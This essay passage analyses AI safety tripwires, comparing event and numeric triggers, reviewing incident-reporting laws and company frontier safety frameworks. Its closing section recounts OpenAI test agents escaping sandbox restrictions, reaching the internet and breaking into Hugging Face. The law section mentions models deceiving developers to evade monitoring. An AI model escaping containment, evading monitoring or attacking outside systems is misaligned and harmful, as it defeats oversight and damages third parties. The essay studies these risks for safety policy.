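More recent figures fit this explanation. NHS England's *Never Events framework consultation 2024* (2026) gives a provisional total of 403 never events for the year to March 2026, the same as the year before, according to LBC's *Mistakes that should never happen harm hundreds of NHS patients* (2026). Operations at the wrong site account for 166 of them, and objects left inside patients for another 121. If we sort all 403 by the 2024 classification, 392 belong to types whose main safeguard is staff behaviour. That doesn't prove weak safeguards are to blame, since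 surgery offers far more opportunities for error than, say, an unrestricted window.

When the service consulted on the scheme, 8% of respondents thought it was effective and 66% considered it unfit for purpose, according to NHS England's *Never Events framework* findings. Respondents chose to take part, so these percentages may not represent all staff. Many respondents said the name encouraged blame. NHS England concluded that in most cases the scheme had not improved safety as intended, but kept it in force while testing alternatives.

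None of this evidence comes from a controlled comparison, but it suggests that listing an event achieves little by itself and that the required action matters more. An AI company whose tripwire leads only to an investigation and a reminder to staff should expect the same incident again. Requiring the company to remove the faulty feature gives it a better chance of preventing a repeat.

### How the two kinds of trigger compare

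| | Number | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow if it needs many observations, though a test score can trigger action before launch | Immediate, once someone notices |
| Ambiguity | Mostly in the method of measurement | Mostly in whether this incident counts |
| Gaming | Choose an easy test, or repeat it until the result is good | Don't look, or classify the incident as something else |
| Data needed | Many observations | One case, and someone able to recognise it |
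| Harm before it triggers | None if it measures ability before launch, otherwise possibly many small harms | At least one case, unless near misses count |

Companies can game scores and event counts in different ways, which the table doesn't fully show. A company has to do something to keep a score low, such as testing lightly, and an outsider who repeats the test may catch it. But it can keep a count of events at zero just by not reading its logs. An event trigger therefore needs a rule that the company must look for events, preferably with a minimum amount of monitoring, and a way for customers and staff to report what they see.

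A company also has to ask how often an event would happen if everything were going acceptably well. At ten million conversations a day, a fault that occurs once in 100 million conversations will appear about every ten days. If one occurrence is intolerable, the company shouldn't launch until it has made the fault much rarer. If occasional occurrences are tolerable, the company should limit their rate, because a rule that halts the service each time will halt it about three times a month, and someone will soon abolish the rule. England's never events now look more like a case for a rate, since about 400 happen every year and nobody can treat each one as a surprise.

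### Is "the model can do X" an event?

Many AI tripwires take the form "the model can do X", which sounds like an event because a model either has an ability or lacks it. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposes six. He wanted each to correspond to a plausible threat and to an ability that might emerge fairly soon. He also looked for a nontrivial chance of damage above $100 billion, or a substantial chance of damage above $10 billion. Finally, he wanted the protections to be hard to build, because a company can adopt easy ones as soon as a risk seems even somewhat plausible.

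He pairs each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so, even if it would be difficult and costly.

| The model can... | Limit eval | What someone must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Guide a non-expert in making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon | Amateurs attempt harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty | Which tasks are equivalent, and how many people must succeed |
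| Raise several modest state weapons programmes to the level of a top team in 2023 | People with some expertise attempt work that normally needs top experts | Who resembles the staff of such a programme |
| Raise a modest state's cyber operations to the level of the best intelligence services | Professionals attack organisations that have agreed to it | Which past operations set the standard |
| Dramatically speed up the discovery of valuable software flaws | Researchers search for flaws with the model's help | How much faster is "dramatically" |
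| Make professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective | Volunteers randomly receive AI persuasion or a traditional method | How much cheaper, and on which subjects |
| Do the work of a top AI company's research teams at similar cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress | The model attempts tasks from real research jobs | Which tasks represent the job, and what pace counts |

The last column shows why these tripwires fall between an event and a number. Karnofsky accepts that some need specific figures, and he offers his own as examples for each company to adjust to its risk tolerance. He complains that the phrases companies used at the time, such as "meaningfully improved assistance", left testers too much room for interpretation.

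In a hypothetical limit eval for the first tripwire, three of 20 amateurs with the model complete the laboratory task, compared with one of 20 with only the internet. If the tripwire is an event, meaning that the model has guided an amateur through the task, that event has occurred three times. If it is a number, meaning a measurable increase in the success rate, the trial is far too small to show one. A company that has not chosen between these definitions before the trial can defend either one afterward.

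Whether one success shows that a model has a dangerous ability depends on the danger. One working cyberattack may be enough, because an attacker can run the model thousands of times and discard the failures. When one amateur succeeds in a laboratory with a model's help, luck or talent may explain more of the result, so a comparison group without the model matters more.

Karnofsky sensibly argues that when a model does well on a limit eval, the company should assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it. The model may still lack the dangerous ability, since a controlled test isn't the real world, but testers have no practical way left to find out. He doesn't always call for a halt. For persuasion, he suggests a closer review, and thinks the best response may sometimes be to let everyone use the model, so that people who break the rules gain no advantage. He also thinks the case for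 the two cyber tripwires is probably weaker than for some others, partly because defenders can use the same abilities to find and fix flaws.

### Event triggers in law

California, New York and the European Union have all made certain AI incidents a legal trigger. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
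- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to bring it out does not count.

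Only the deception rule can apply before anyone suffers harm. Stealing a model's weights would not trigger the theft rule until somebody was hurt. A break-in like the one OpenAI's agents carried out at Hugging Face in July 2026 would not meet the loss-of-control rule unless it caused injury.

Under SB 53, the developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law doesn't require the developer to withdraw the model, but large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. A large developer that promises in its framework to halt after such an incident could therefore be fined if it doesn't.

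New York's RAISE Act uses the same term, defines it much as California does, and gives developers 72 hours to report. It does not require a halt either. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law omits the ban.

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" more broadly. It covers a malfunction or other incident in an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

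- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Providers of systems that the act classes as high-risk normally have up to 15 days to report, but only ten after a death and two after a disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report "without undue delay", which the EU's code of practice defines as two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. The code counts the theft of a model's weights as a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is injured, so it would cover the theft that California's rule misses.

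In Europe, a serious incident stops deployment only if someone decides to stop it after the incident is reported. The provider of a high-risk system has to investigate and take corrective action, and national authorities can order a withdrawal. For general-purpose models, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict or recall the model.

In all three places, the law specifies an event and a deadline for reporting it but leaves open whether the model stays on sale. A developer that wants an incident to stop a deployment has to write that rule itself. The deadlines generally run from when a company discovers an incident or becomes aware of it, so if a company monitors its models poorly, the reporting period may start late or never.

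### How much evidence should be enough to act?

An event rarely proves that a model is dangerous, and waiting for proof may allow too much harm. The company can work out how much evidence it needs by comparing the losses from two mistakes. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, F the loss from a false alarm (acting when the model is safe), and M the loss from a miss (failing to act when it is dangerous).

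If the company acts, its expected loss is (1 − p) × F. If it doesn't, its expected loss is p × M. It should act when:

p × M > (1 − p) × F

Rearranging gives:

p > F ÷ (F + M)

For example, if a false alarm causes a six-week delay that costs $20 million and a miss costs $1.98 billion, or 99 times as much, the company should act once the probability of danger exceeds 1%. If a miss costs only nine times as much, the company should wait until the probability exceeds 10%.

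The result depends on whose costs go into the formula. A company that expects to pay only a tenth of the damage from an attack would set M at $198 million and wait for a probability of about 9%. It could be honest about its evidence and still act far too late for everyone else, which is a good reason for a regulator to set the ratio.

The probability that justifies acting also depends on the action. If the company could prevent the attack by switching off biology answers for two days, at a cost of $1 million, it should do so once the probability of an attack reaches about 1 in 2,000. A single ambiguous event can therefore justify a short restriction and an urgent investigation even when it couldn't justify cancelling a product. If a tripwire's only action is expensive, it will tend to trigger late, because nobody will want to take that action on weak evidence.

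Acting on weak evidence means that most alarms will be false. Imagine 10,000 models, of which 1%, or 100, are dangerous. A test detects 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones:

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms (about 15%) are true, but that is well above the 1% chance of danger at which the company should act. With the costs above, the 495 false alarms cost $9.9 billion in unnecessary delays, while the 90 true ones prevent losses of about $178 billion. After a test with no alarm, the chance that a model is dangerous falls to about 0.1%, which is low enough to launch.

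The engineer who wanted a second run might propose repeating the test after an alarm and launching if the model passes. Even if the two tests are independent, nine dangerous models would pass the second one, along with 470 safe ones. A model that passes would then have about a 1.9% chance of being dangerous, which is still above the limit. By its own estimate of the costs, the company should delay a model that has failed once and passed once.

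If 85% of alarms turn out to be false, the staff who raised them will look overcautious, and managers will start to take later alarms less seriously. The company can publish the expected share of false alarms beforehand so that a false alarm doesn't look like a failure of the rule.

The same arithmetic shows when one event is strong evidence. Suppose dangerous models have a 50% chance of breaking out of their test environment, and safe ones have a chance of about 1 in 1,000. Among the 10,000 models, about 50 dangerous and ten safe ones would break out, so a model that broke out would have an 83% chance of being dangerous. One breakout is enough because safe models so rarely break out. But half the dangerous models wouldn't break out, so the company can't treat the absence of a breakout as clearance.

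### Checking repeatedly without crying wolf

After launch, a company can check its data every week, and each check is another chance for a false alarm. Clinical trial researchers have the same problem when they look at early results to decide whether to stop a trial.

In a typical trial, researchers accept a 5% risk of finding a difference between two treatments when none exists. That figure assumes they look at the results once, at the end. If they look at five equally spaced points and stop whenever the result passes the usual 5% test, the risk rises to about 14%, because each look is another chance for a random swing to mislead them. Five unrelated tests would raise the risk to 23% (1 − 0.95⁵), but each look includes all the earlier data, so the results tend to resemble one another. With ten looks, the risk is about 19%.

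Statisticians correct for this with a stopping boundary, which requires stronger evidence at each look than a single test would, so that the total risk of a false positive stays at 5%. The Pocock boundary uses the same threshold every time. With five looks, researchers stop only if a difference that large would arise by chance less than about 1.6% of the time. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary starts much stricter, at roughly 1 in 200,000 on the first look, and relaxes to about 4% on the last, so stopping early is difficult but the final threshold is close to the usual 5%.

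In clinical trials, an independent committee usually sees the unblinded results and advises the sponsor. Committees often require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit, and they treat the statistical stopping boundary as a guide because no formula can cover every situation. Trials also have event triggers. In September 2020, AstraZeneca paused its Covid-19 vaccine trials worldwide after one participant developed an unexplained neurological illness. The British trial resumed within a week and the American one after nearly seven weeks. One case was not enough to calculate a rate, but the pause gave investigators time to examine it.

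The invented company could apply the same reasoning to its filters. Say it audits 10,000 conversations a week and considers an average of two dangerous answers acceptable. Even if the average stays at two, it will find five or more in about 5% of weeks by chance. An alarm set at five would have a 94% chance of going off falsely at least once a year. Setting it at eight reduces that chance to about 6%.

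Raising the alarm level slows detection. If a fault triples the true average to six, an alarm at five will detect it after 1.4 weeks on average, and an alarm at eight after 3.9. During the extra two and a half weeks, every customer uses filters that fail three times as often as they should. A clinical statistician might choose eight, since a false discovery can mislead doctors for years. The AI company may do better with five, because a missed fault could do far more harm than a false alarm. It could also use both levels, running a larger audit the same day at five and restricting the service at eight.

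Correcting for repeated tests matters most when the repetition helps the company. If a dangerous model has a 5% chance of passing a safety test by luck, a company that runs five independent tests and reports only the best result has a 23% chance of clearing the model. A rule for clearing a model should therefore fix the number of attempts in advance and count all of them, but a rule for stopping one can tolerate more false alarms, as long as the first action causes little disruption and is easy to reverse.

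### When to use both

An event is the better trigger when a danger is intolerable even once, or when it has no meaningful rate because nobody knows how many opportunities it had to occur. A number is better when the company can measure something that changes gradually enough to leave time to respond before harm occurs. Most launches involve both kinds of danger. A model can score well below a numerical limit and then do something alarming that the test didn't cover. An event trigger can also go months without firing only because nobody has yet tried to misuse the model.

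For the invented company, the limit of 50% on its 200 questions would still determine whether the model needs filters before launch. The weekly audit would then show whether the filters were getting worse. A separate event trigger would cover any confirmed case in which a customer got usable instructions for a dangerous pathogen, whether or not the customer acted on them. The company would switch off biology answers within 24 hours of such a case and keep them off until a named reviewer outside the product team approved their return. If staff couldn't agree whether the instructions were usable, they would have to treat the case as confirmed, much as American hospitals must analyse an event they can't classify.

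Neither trigger should be able to cancel the other. The company should not ignore a confirmed case because the test score was low, since the case may show that the test missed something. A year without confirmed cases doesn't justify raising the 50% limit unless the company can show how many people tried to get past its filters and failed.

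## What have developers and lawmakers committed to?

The large AI developers publish long policies, but these mostly describe dangerous abilities in words and leave senior staff to decide whether a model has them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. In May 2026, the company said the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026), and it was still applying the framework in August (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). The other main frameworks are newer. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) date from April 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July and was the company's fourth revision since the start of April.

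### Help with biological weapons

All four companies set a level at which a model's help with biological weapons calls for stronger protection.

| Company | What the model can do | What the company must then do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ("High") | Give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Secure the model during development, and have strong safeguards against misuse before external release | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
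| Anthropic | "Significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Keep protections at least as strong as those it switched on in May 2025 | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google DeepMind | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Secure the weights and, before external release, make a safety case that the remaining risk is acceptable | "The appropriate governance function" |
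| Meta ("high") | "Substantially contribute" to a scenario such as a small, low-skilled group succeeding at complex laboratory work | Release only with safeguards that bring the risk down to "moderate or lower" | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |

The only number in the second column is a year. The rest depends on words such as "meaningful" and "significantly", and the companies' definitions don't clarify them much. Meta says a model substantially contributes to an outcome if it is "a material factor", so its staff must decide what counts as material.

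OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 is still useful because the baseline is fixed. If the baseline moved with each new model, ten small increases could add up to a large one without any one of them crossing the threshold. Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic offers a world with only the best models of 2023 as a baseline for its threshold on novel weapons.

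However, companies may still consider rivals' models when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If another company's equally capable model has weaker protections, Google DeepMind may treat that as a reason to think its own release adds little risk. OpenAI also considers what others have released, but it may lower its safeguards because of a rival only if it has rigorously confirmed that the rival released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival, though this last condition would still let it lower its safeguards further if the rival did.

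### From a test score to a decision

At OpenAI, the invented company's 50% would be an "indicative threshold", a score set beforehand that suggests a model may have reached a dangerous level. Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests on the model and sends the results to its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group can decide that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attack by expert testers. Its decision reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

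A score of 52% would therefore start an inquiry at OpenAI but wouldn't settle the outcome. The engineer and the biologist could both put their objections to the committee. This process may well produce a better answer than a mechanical rule, but the framework doesn't give the indicative thresholds, so a reader can't tell from it how often the committee departs from them.

The cyberattack section of Meta's framework comes closest to a mechanical rule. Testers give the model simple hacking challenges, each with one target and few defences, and measure how likely it is to succeed at least once in ten attempts. If the result is below 75% in every category of challenge, Meta rates the model's risk "moderate or lower". Otherwise, Meta provisionally rates the risk "high" and doesn't release the model in that form until harder tests are complete.

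This rule is fairly strict. If all the challenges in a category were equally hard, a model that solved each one on only 13% of its attempts would reach 75% over ten attempts. The provisional rating also means Meta gains nothing by delaying the harder tests. To confirm the "high" rating, Meta looks for reliable success on realistic tasks. One of its examples works like an event trigger, which is met if the model breaks into a simulated corporate network from start to finish without setting off an alarm at least once in ten attempts.

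Meta's safeguard thresholds are much looser. For a model rated above "moderate or lower", its illustrative standard is that at least 80% of the model's responses to a test of dangerous biology questions are refusals or otherwise safe. The minimum falls to 40% when testers use typical methods of attack.

Suppose the invented company's filters stopped only 40% of malicious groups. Of 50 groups a year, 30 would get through instead of 2.5. To keep the company within its yearly limit, the model could add no more than 1 in 300,000 to each group's chance of success, instead of 1 in 25,000. The comparison is rough, because one unsafe answer on a benchmark falls far short of a successful attack. Meta also says it may raise the figures for more dangerous models, and it requires strong additional evidence that its safeguards resist attack. Even so, 40% seems low for a model that Meta has already decided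 could, without safeguards, contribute to a catastrophe.

OpenAI avoids this criticism by giving no figure. Under its Preparedness Framework (PF), staff must choose how to measure each safeguard and what level it must reach, but the framework doesn't set that level. Outsiders therefore have no specific number to dispute, as they do with Meta's 40%. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman found the document clearer than the version it replaced, but objected that its sections on safeguards don't specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

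### Before release, or before training?

Most of these rules take effect at release. Google DeepMind requires protections against misuse only for external deployment, not for internal use or further development, though it does require security for the model's weights. OpenAI's "High" level for cyberattacks also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company.

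OpenAI's "Critical" level applies during development. In biology, a model reaches this level if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the worst known biological agents, or if it can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help. In cybersecurity, one way to reach the level is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI says it will halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It had not yet written that standard in 2025, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached the level.

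Meta also has a critical level that covers development. At that level, Meta can continue work if it has put safeguards in place and shown that they reduce the risk enough, whereas the instruction in the first version of the framework was "Stop".

Google DeepMind has come closest to adopting the alert rule described earlier. It sets thresholds designed to trigger an alert if a model might reach a critical level before its next assessment. The company doesn't publish the threshold values, and after an alert it may adjust the threshold if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level. The 2026 version of its framework also added "tracked" levels for biological and similar weapons, and for models that might evade basic oversight. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, describes these levels as a way to begin assessing and reducing risks before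 they become critical.

### AI that speeds up AI research

All four companies also watch for AI that could take over AI research, since new dangers might then appear faster than anyone could test for them. Their thresholds for this ability contain more numbers, but the numbers measure different things.

OpenAI says a model reaches the High level when its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The only specific requirement at this level is tighter security. A model reaches the Critical level if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", for which OpenAI gives no test. It also reaches that level if it produces a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (four weeks, for example) and keeps this up for several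 months. At the Critical level, development must halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI calls the second test a lagging indicator. If the company waited three months to confirm that the pace was real, it would make about as much progress before the halt began as it would have made in 15 months at the 2024 rate. The superhuman researcher is supposed to give earlier warning, but there is no test for one, so the company's leaders would have to judge for themselves whether they had one.

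Anthropic also has two tests. The first is whether its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is whether the pace of AI progress has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to, with automated research plausibly a major reason. The new pace must be double both what Anthropic would have expected without AI's help and the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. The trend must also seem likely to accelerate further if it continues.

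Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as making two years' progress in one. For example, if training runs normally grow threefold in a year and methods become three times as efficient, a normal year's progress is ninefold, and double that rate is 81-fold, not 18-fold. On the same scale, five times the normal rate would be about 59,000-fold, so OpenAI's numerical test for a halt requires a far greater acceleration than Anthropic's threshold does, though the two companies' baselines differ.

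In July 2026, Anthropic settled a case that its earlier wording had left open. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but AI tools brought it back to normal. Anthropic says this would not cross the threshold, because it wants to detect research that keeps accelerating, and the trend in this case might just continue. This choice is coherent, but some of the dangers Anthropic lists don't depend on acceleration. For example, it worries that AI systems might do much of the research behind its risk assessments, which could happen at any pace of progress. The first test would detect this only if AI could replace the entire research staff.

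Anthropic has the lower numerical threshold, but crossing it has milder consequences. The company would carry out ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, check its models for dangerous tendencies, improve its own attack testing, and publish a report reviewed by at least one outside expert. It lists stricter measures separately as recommendations for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following them alone.

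Anthropic promises to delay a model this capable in only two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. If the race is close and one rival is careless, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

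Google DeepMind's lower threshold is AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", but it doesn't specify a rate. Its higher threshold is a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost. For the higher threshold, it recommends the fourth of five security levels on a RAND scale, but says the whole field must adopt that level. It also allows itself to accept a lower security level if, for example, that matches the security of similar models elsewhere.

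Meta tries to measure acceleration in AI progress by how quickly models saturate new benchmarks. It would treat progress as substantially faster if, over an 18-month period, a model saturated at least two new benchmarks in each of several fields, each within six months of the benchmark's release. This test relies on the rapid saturation that makes benchmarks poor thresholds, but someone has to decide what counts as saturated. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended so heavily on the software around it that the same model could have passed or failed Meta's test.

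Meta's first checkpoint for automated research has a similar gap. A model reaches it by "consistently" completing software tasks that take a professional two hours or more, but the framework doesn't specify what success rate counts as consistent. In METR's tests, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed two hours at a 50% success rate but fell far short at 80%.

### What the law requires a framework to contain

Lawmakers have largely built on these company policies, which GovAI describes as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

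Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The duty covers developers of models above the state's compute line that have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must describe how it:

- sets thresholds for judging whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and tests models against them
- applies safeguards as a result, and reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
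- uses outside assessors
- protects unreleased weights and responds to critical safety incidents
- manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including from a model that gets round its oversight
- takes account of recognised standards, makes sure its staff follow the framework, and decides when to update it

The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, along with the reasons for it. The state can fine the developer up to $1 million for a violation. But the law doesn't specify thresholds or require them to be numerical. A company that promises to hold back models with "meaningful" capabilities has to keep that promise, but to enforce it, a prosecutor would have to prove what "meaningful" meant.

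The EU's code of practice goes further, requiring developers that sign it to define risk tiers for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people. Developers must base the tiers on what models can do, and may also use estimates of risk or of how a model tends to behave. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached.

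The developer must then explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It has to leave a safety margin for weak elicitation, later improvements in the model, and safeguards that work less well than expected. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer can't go ahead until it has reduced the risk. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in July 2025, but the AI Act still applies to the company.

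OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet both the California and European requirements. It defines three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and the top two for cyberattacks and weapons closely follow the wording of OpenAI's existing High and Critical levels. OpenAI says its cyber tiers seek "to quantify model capabilities", but the only figure in any of the tiers is again the year 2021. It describes no tiers for manipulation because it thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That falls short of the measurable tiers the code calls for, though this document is a public summary of a fuller framework.

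The requirement to have a tier not yet reached may also matter soon. OpenAI's highest cyber tier, the third, has the same definition as its Critical level, and in August OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. If OpenAI treats Astra as having reached the third tier, it will need to add a fourth.

### A size of disaster is not a limit on risk

Laws and company policies contain some precise figures for harm that are easy to mistake for risk thresholds. SB 53 sets the line for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's framework sets a much higher bar, defining "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

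These figures set how severe an incident must be for the rules to apply (N on an F/N curve), but they don't limit how likely it may be (F). SB 53 covers risks that are "foreseeable and material". One developer could estimate the yearly chance of such an incident at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 100,000, and both could publish a framework, follow it and comply.

How large a disaster must be to count still affects which dangers a company looks for. An attack that killed 200 people would count as catastrophic under California's law but not as severe harm under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, unless it also injured thousands or caused enormous economic damage. This is one reason OpenAI now has two frameworks with different definitions.

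### How outsiders rate the frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies and lists capability thresholds first among the elements they share. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process.

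The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%, so the low scores partly reflect gaps shared by the whole industry. Almost none of the frameworks set a numerical risk tolerance, specified the capabilities at which the company would pause development, or had a systematic way to look for unknown risks.

These percentages depend on the researchers' view of good practice. Two of them, Campos and Papadatos, had earlier proposed that developers state a numerical risk tolerance, so it isn't surprising that companies lost marks for not having one. The study also scored only documents, so a company could score well while ignoring its framework, or score badly while managing risks well. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have since revised their frameworks, so the scores don't describe their current policies.

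The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, also found that most of the indicators in companies' frameworks are qualitative. For its *AI Safety Index*, the institute gathers public documents and companies' survey answers, and a panel of independent experts grades each company. No company received an overall grade above C+ in the winter 2025 edition, though the grades cover much more than thresholds. The institute has called for a pause in AI development, but its finding about the indicators is easy to check against the frameworks. It still holds for the 2026 versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks and is less true of Meta's.

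### Why developers prefer judgement

Companies are most willing to use numbers for early screening, as with Meta's 75% and OpenAI's indicative thresholds. They also use them to describe how fast research is moving and occasionally to set a minimum for safeguards. xAI also has numerical criteria. But none of the four main frameworks sets a limit on the probability of a catastrophe, and in all four, people decide whether the model is dangerous and whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

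Anthropic gives the fullest explanation for this. When it dropped its prespecified tests in October 2024, it argued that such tests could miss new dangers or be stricter than necessary, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each in advance. Its first policy had called for a sixfold safety buffer between a model and the next danger level, but after a year Anthropic admitted that its evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict one with confidence. In 2026 it also stopped listing specific controls for future levels of ability, which it had found "overly rigid".

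The other companies make similar points. Google DeepMind says its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing. Meta calls evaluating AI models a nascent science and has no fixed set of tests for every model. OpenAI treats the result of any single attempt to bring out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do, which is a good reason not to clear a model on its score alone.

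These are good reasons not to commit to one test for several years, but much weaker reasons not to commit to a test, a cut-off and a method shortly before each launch, when the company knows which tests still work. OpenAI already sets its indicative thresholds in advance, so it could publish them before testing begins and promise to explain any decision that departs from them. The committee could still use its discretion, and outsiders could see when it did.

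Anthropic has described the drawbacks of relying on judgement. In February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold it used at the time, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, so that protection didn't depend entirely on the assessment. Its current policy also acknowledges that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Anthropic would prefer third parties to decide whether a developer's argument is good enough, but for now its own chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer usually decide. The board and a separate trust must also approve any argument that relies heavily on what competitors are doing.

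## Why do tripwires trip too late?

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They downloaded four private code repositories and obtained limited internal data. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already had a Critical level for models with extreme hacking ability, but the company did not say that any model might have reached it until 7 August, 25 days after the break-in ended. That model, Astra, was not one of the two that had broken in.

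### A rule for the wrong stage

| Date (2026) | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training exchanged messages and reached the internet, despite restrictions on both | A team noticed, but training continued |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to a hacking evaluation | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashed an internal service | Staff fixed the flaws they knew of and resumed the evaluations |
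| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | OpenAI did not detect it |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect it |
| 19–21 July | An alert went off about activity in OpenAI's own systems | Staff stopped the evaluation, found the link to Hugging Face and disclosed it |
| 7 August | Tests of Astra could not rule out the Critical level | OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls |
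| 18 August | | OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run |
| 28 August | | OpenAI restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Further tests put Astra at the Critical level | OpenAI designated it Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist at hard tasks and work with other agents, and never meant to release it. OpenAI had rated Sol High for hacking ability, one level below Critical, but its summary of the incident gives no rating for the research model. The framework covers agents used only inside the company if they represent a substantial increase in capability,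 which left OpenAI to judge whether the research model qualified.

A higher rating might have come too late anyway. Even the safeguards for the Critical level, which apply "irrespective of deployment plans", start only once the company has found out what the model can do, and the agents broke out during a test meant to find that out. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full ability, so the models had reduced protection before the company knew what they could do.

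OpenAI already had better safeguards in production, and it believes they would have prevented the incident. In a later test, the models' tendency to attack the systems around them fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI ran them with ChatGPT's software and instructions.

Testers can't switch on every safeguard, because refusals would hide what the model can do. Isolation and monitoring would not, so a rule could require both before a model's first hacking test, at the strength required for the next level up. This would be a "cannot rule out" rule for untested models. An earlier alert about Astra would not have helped Hugging Face, but this rule would have applied to the July evaluations.

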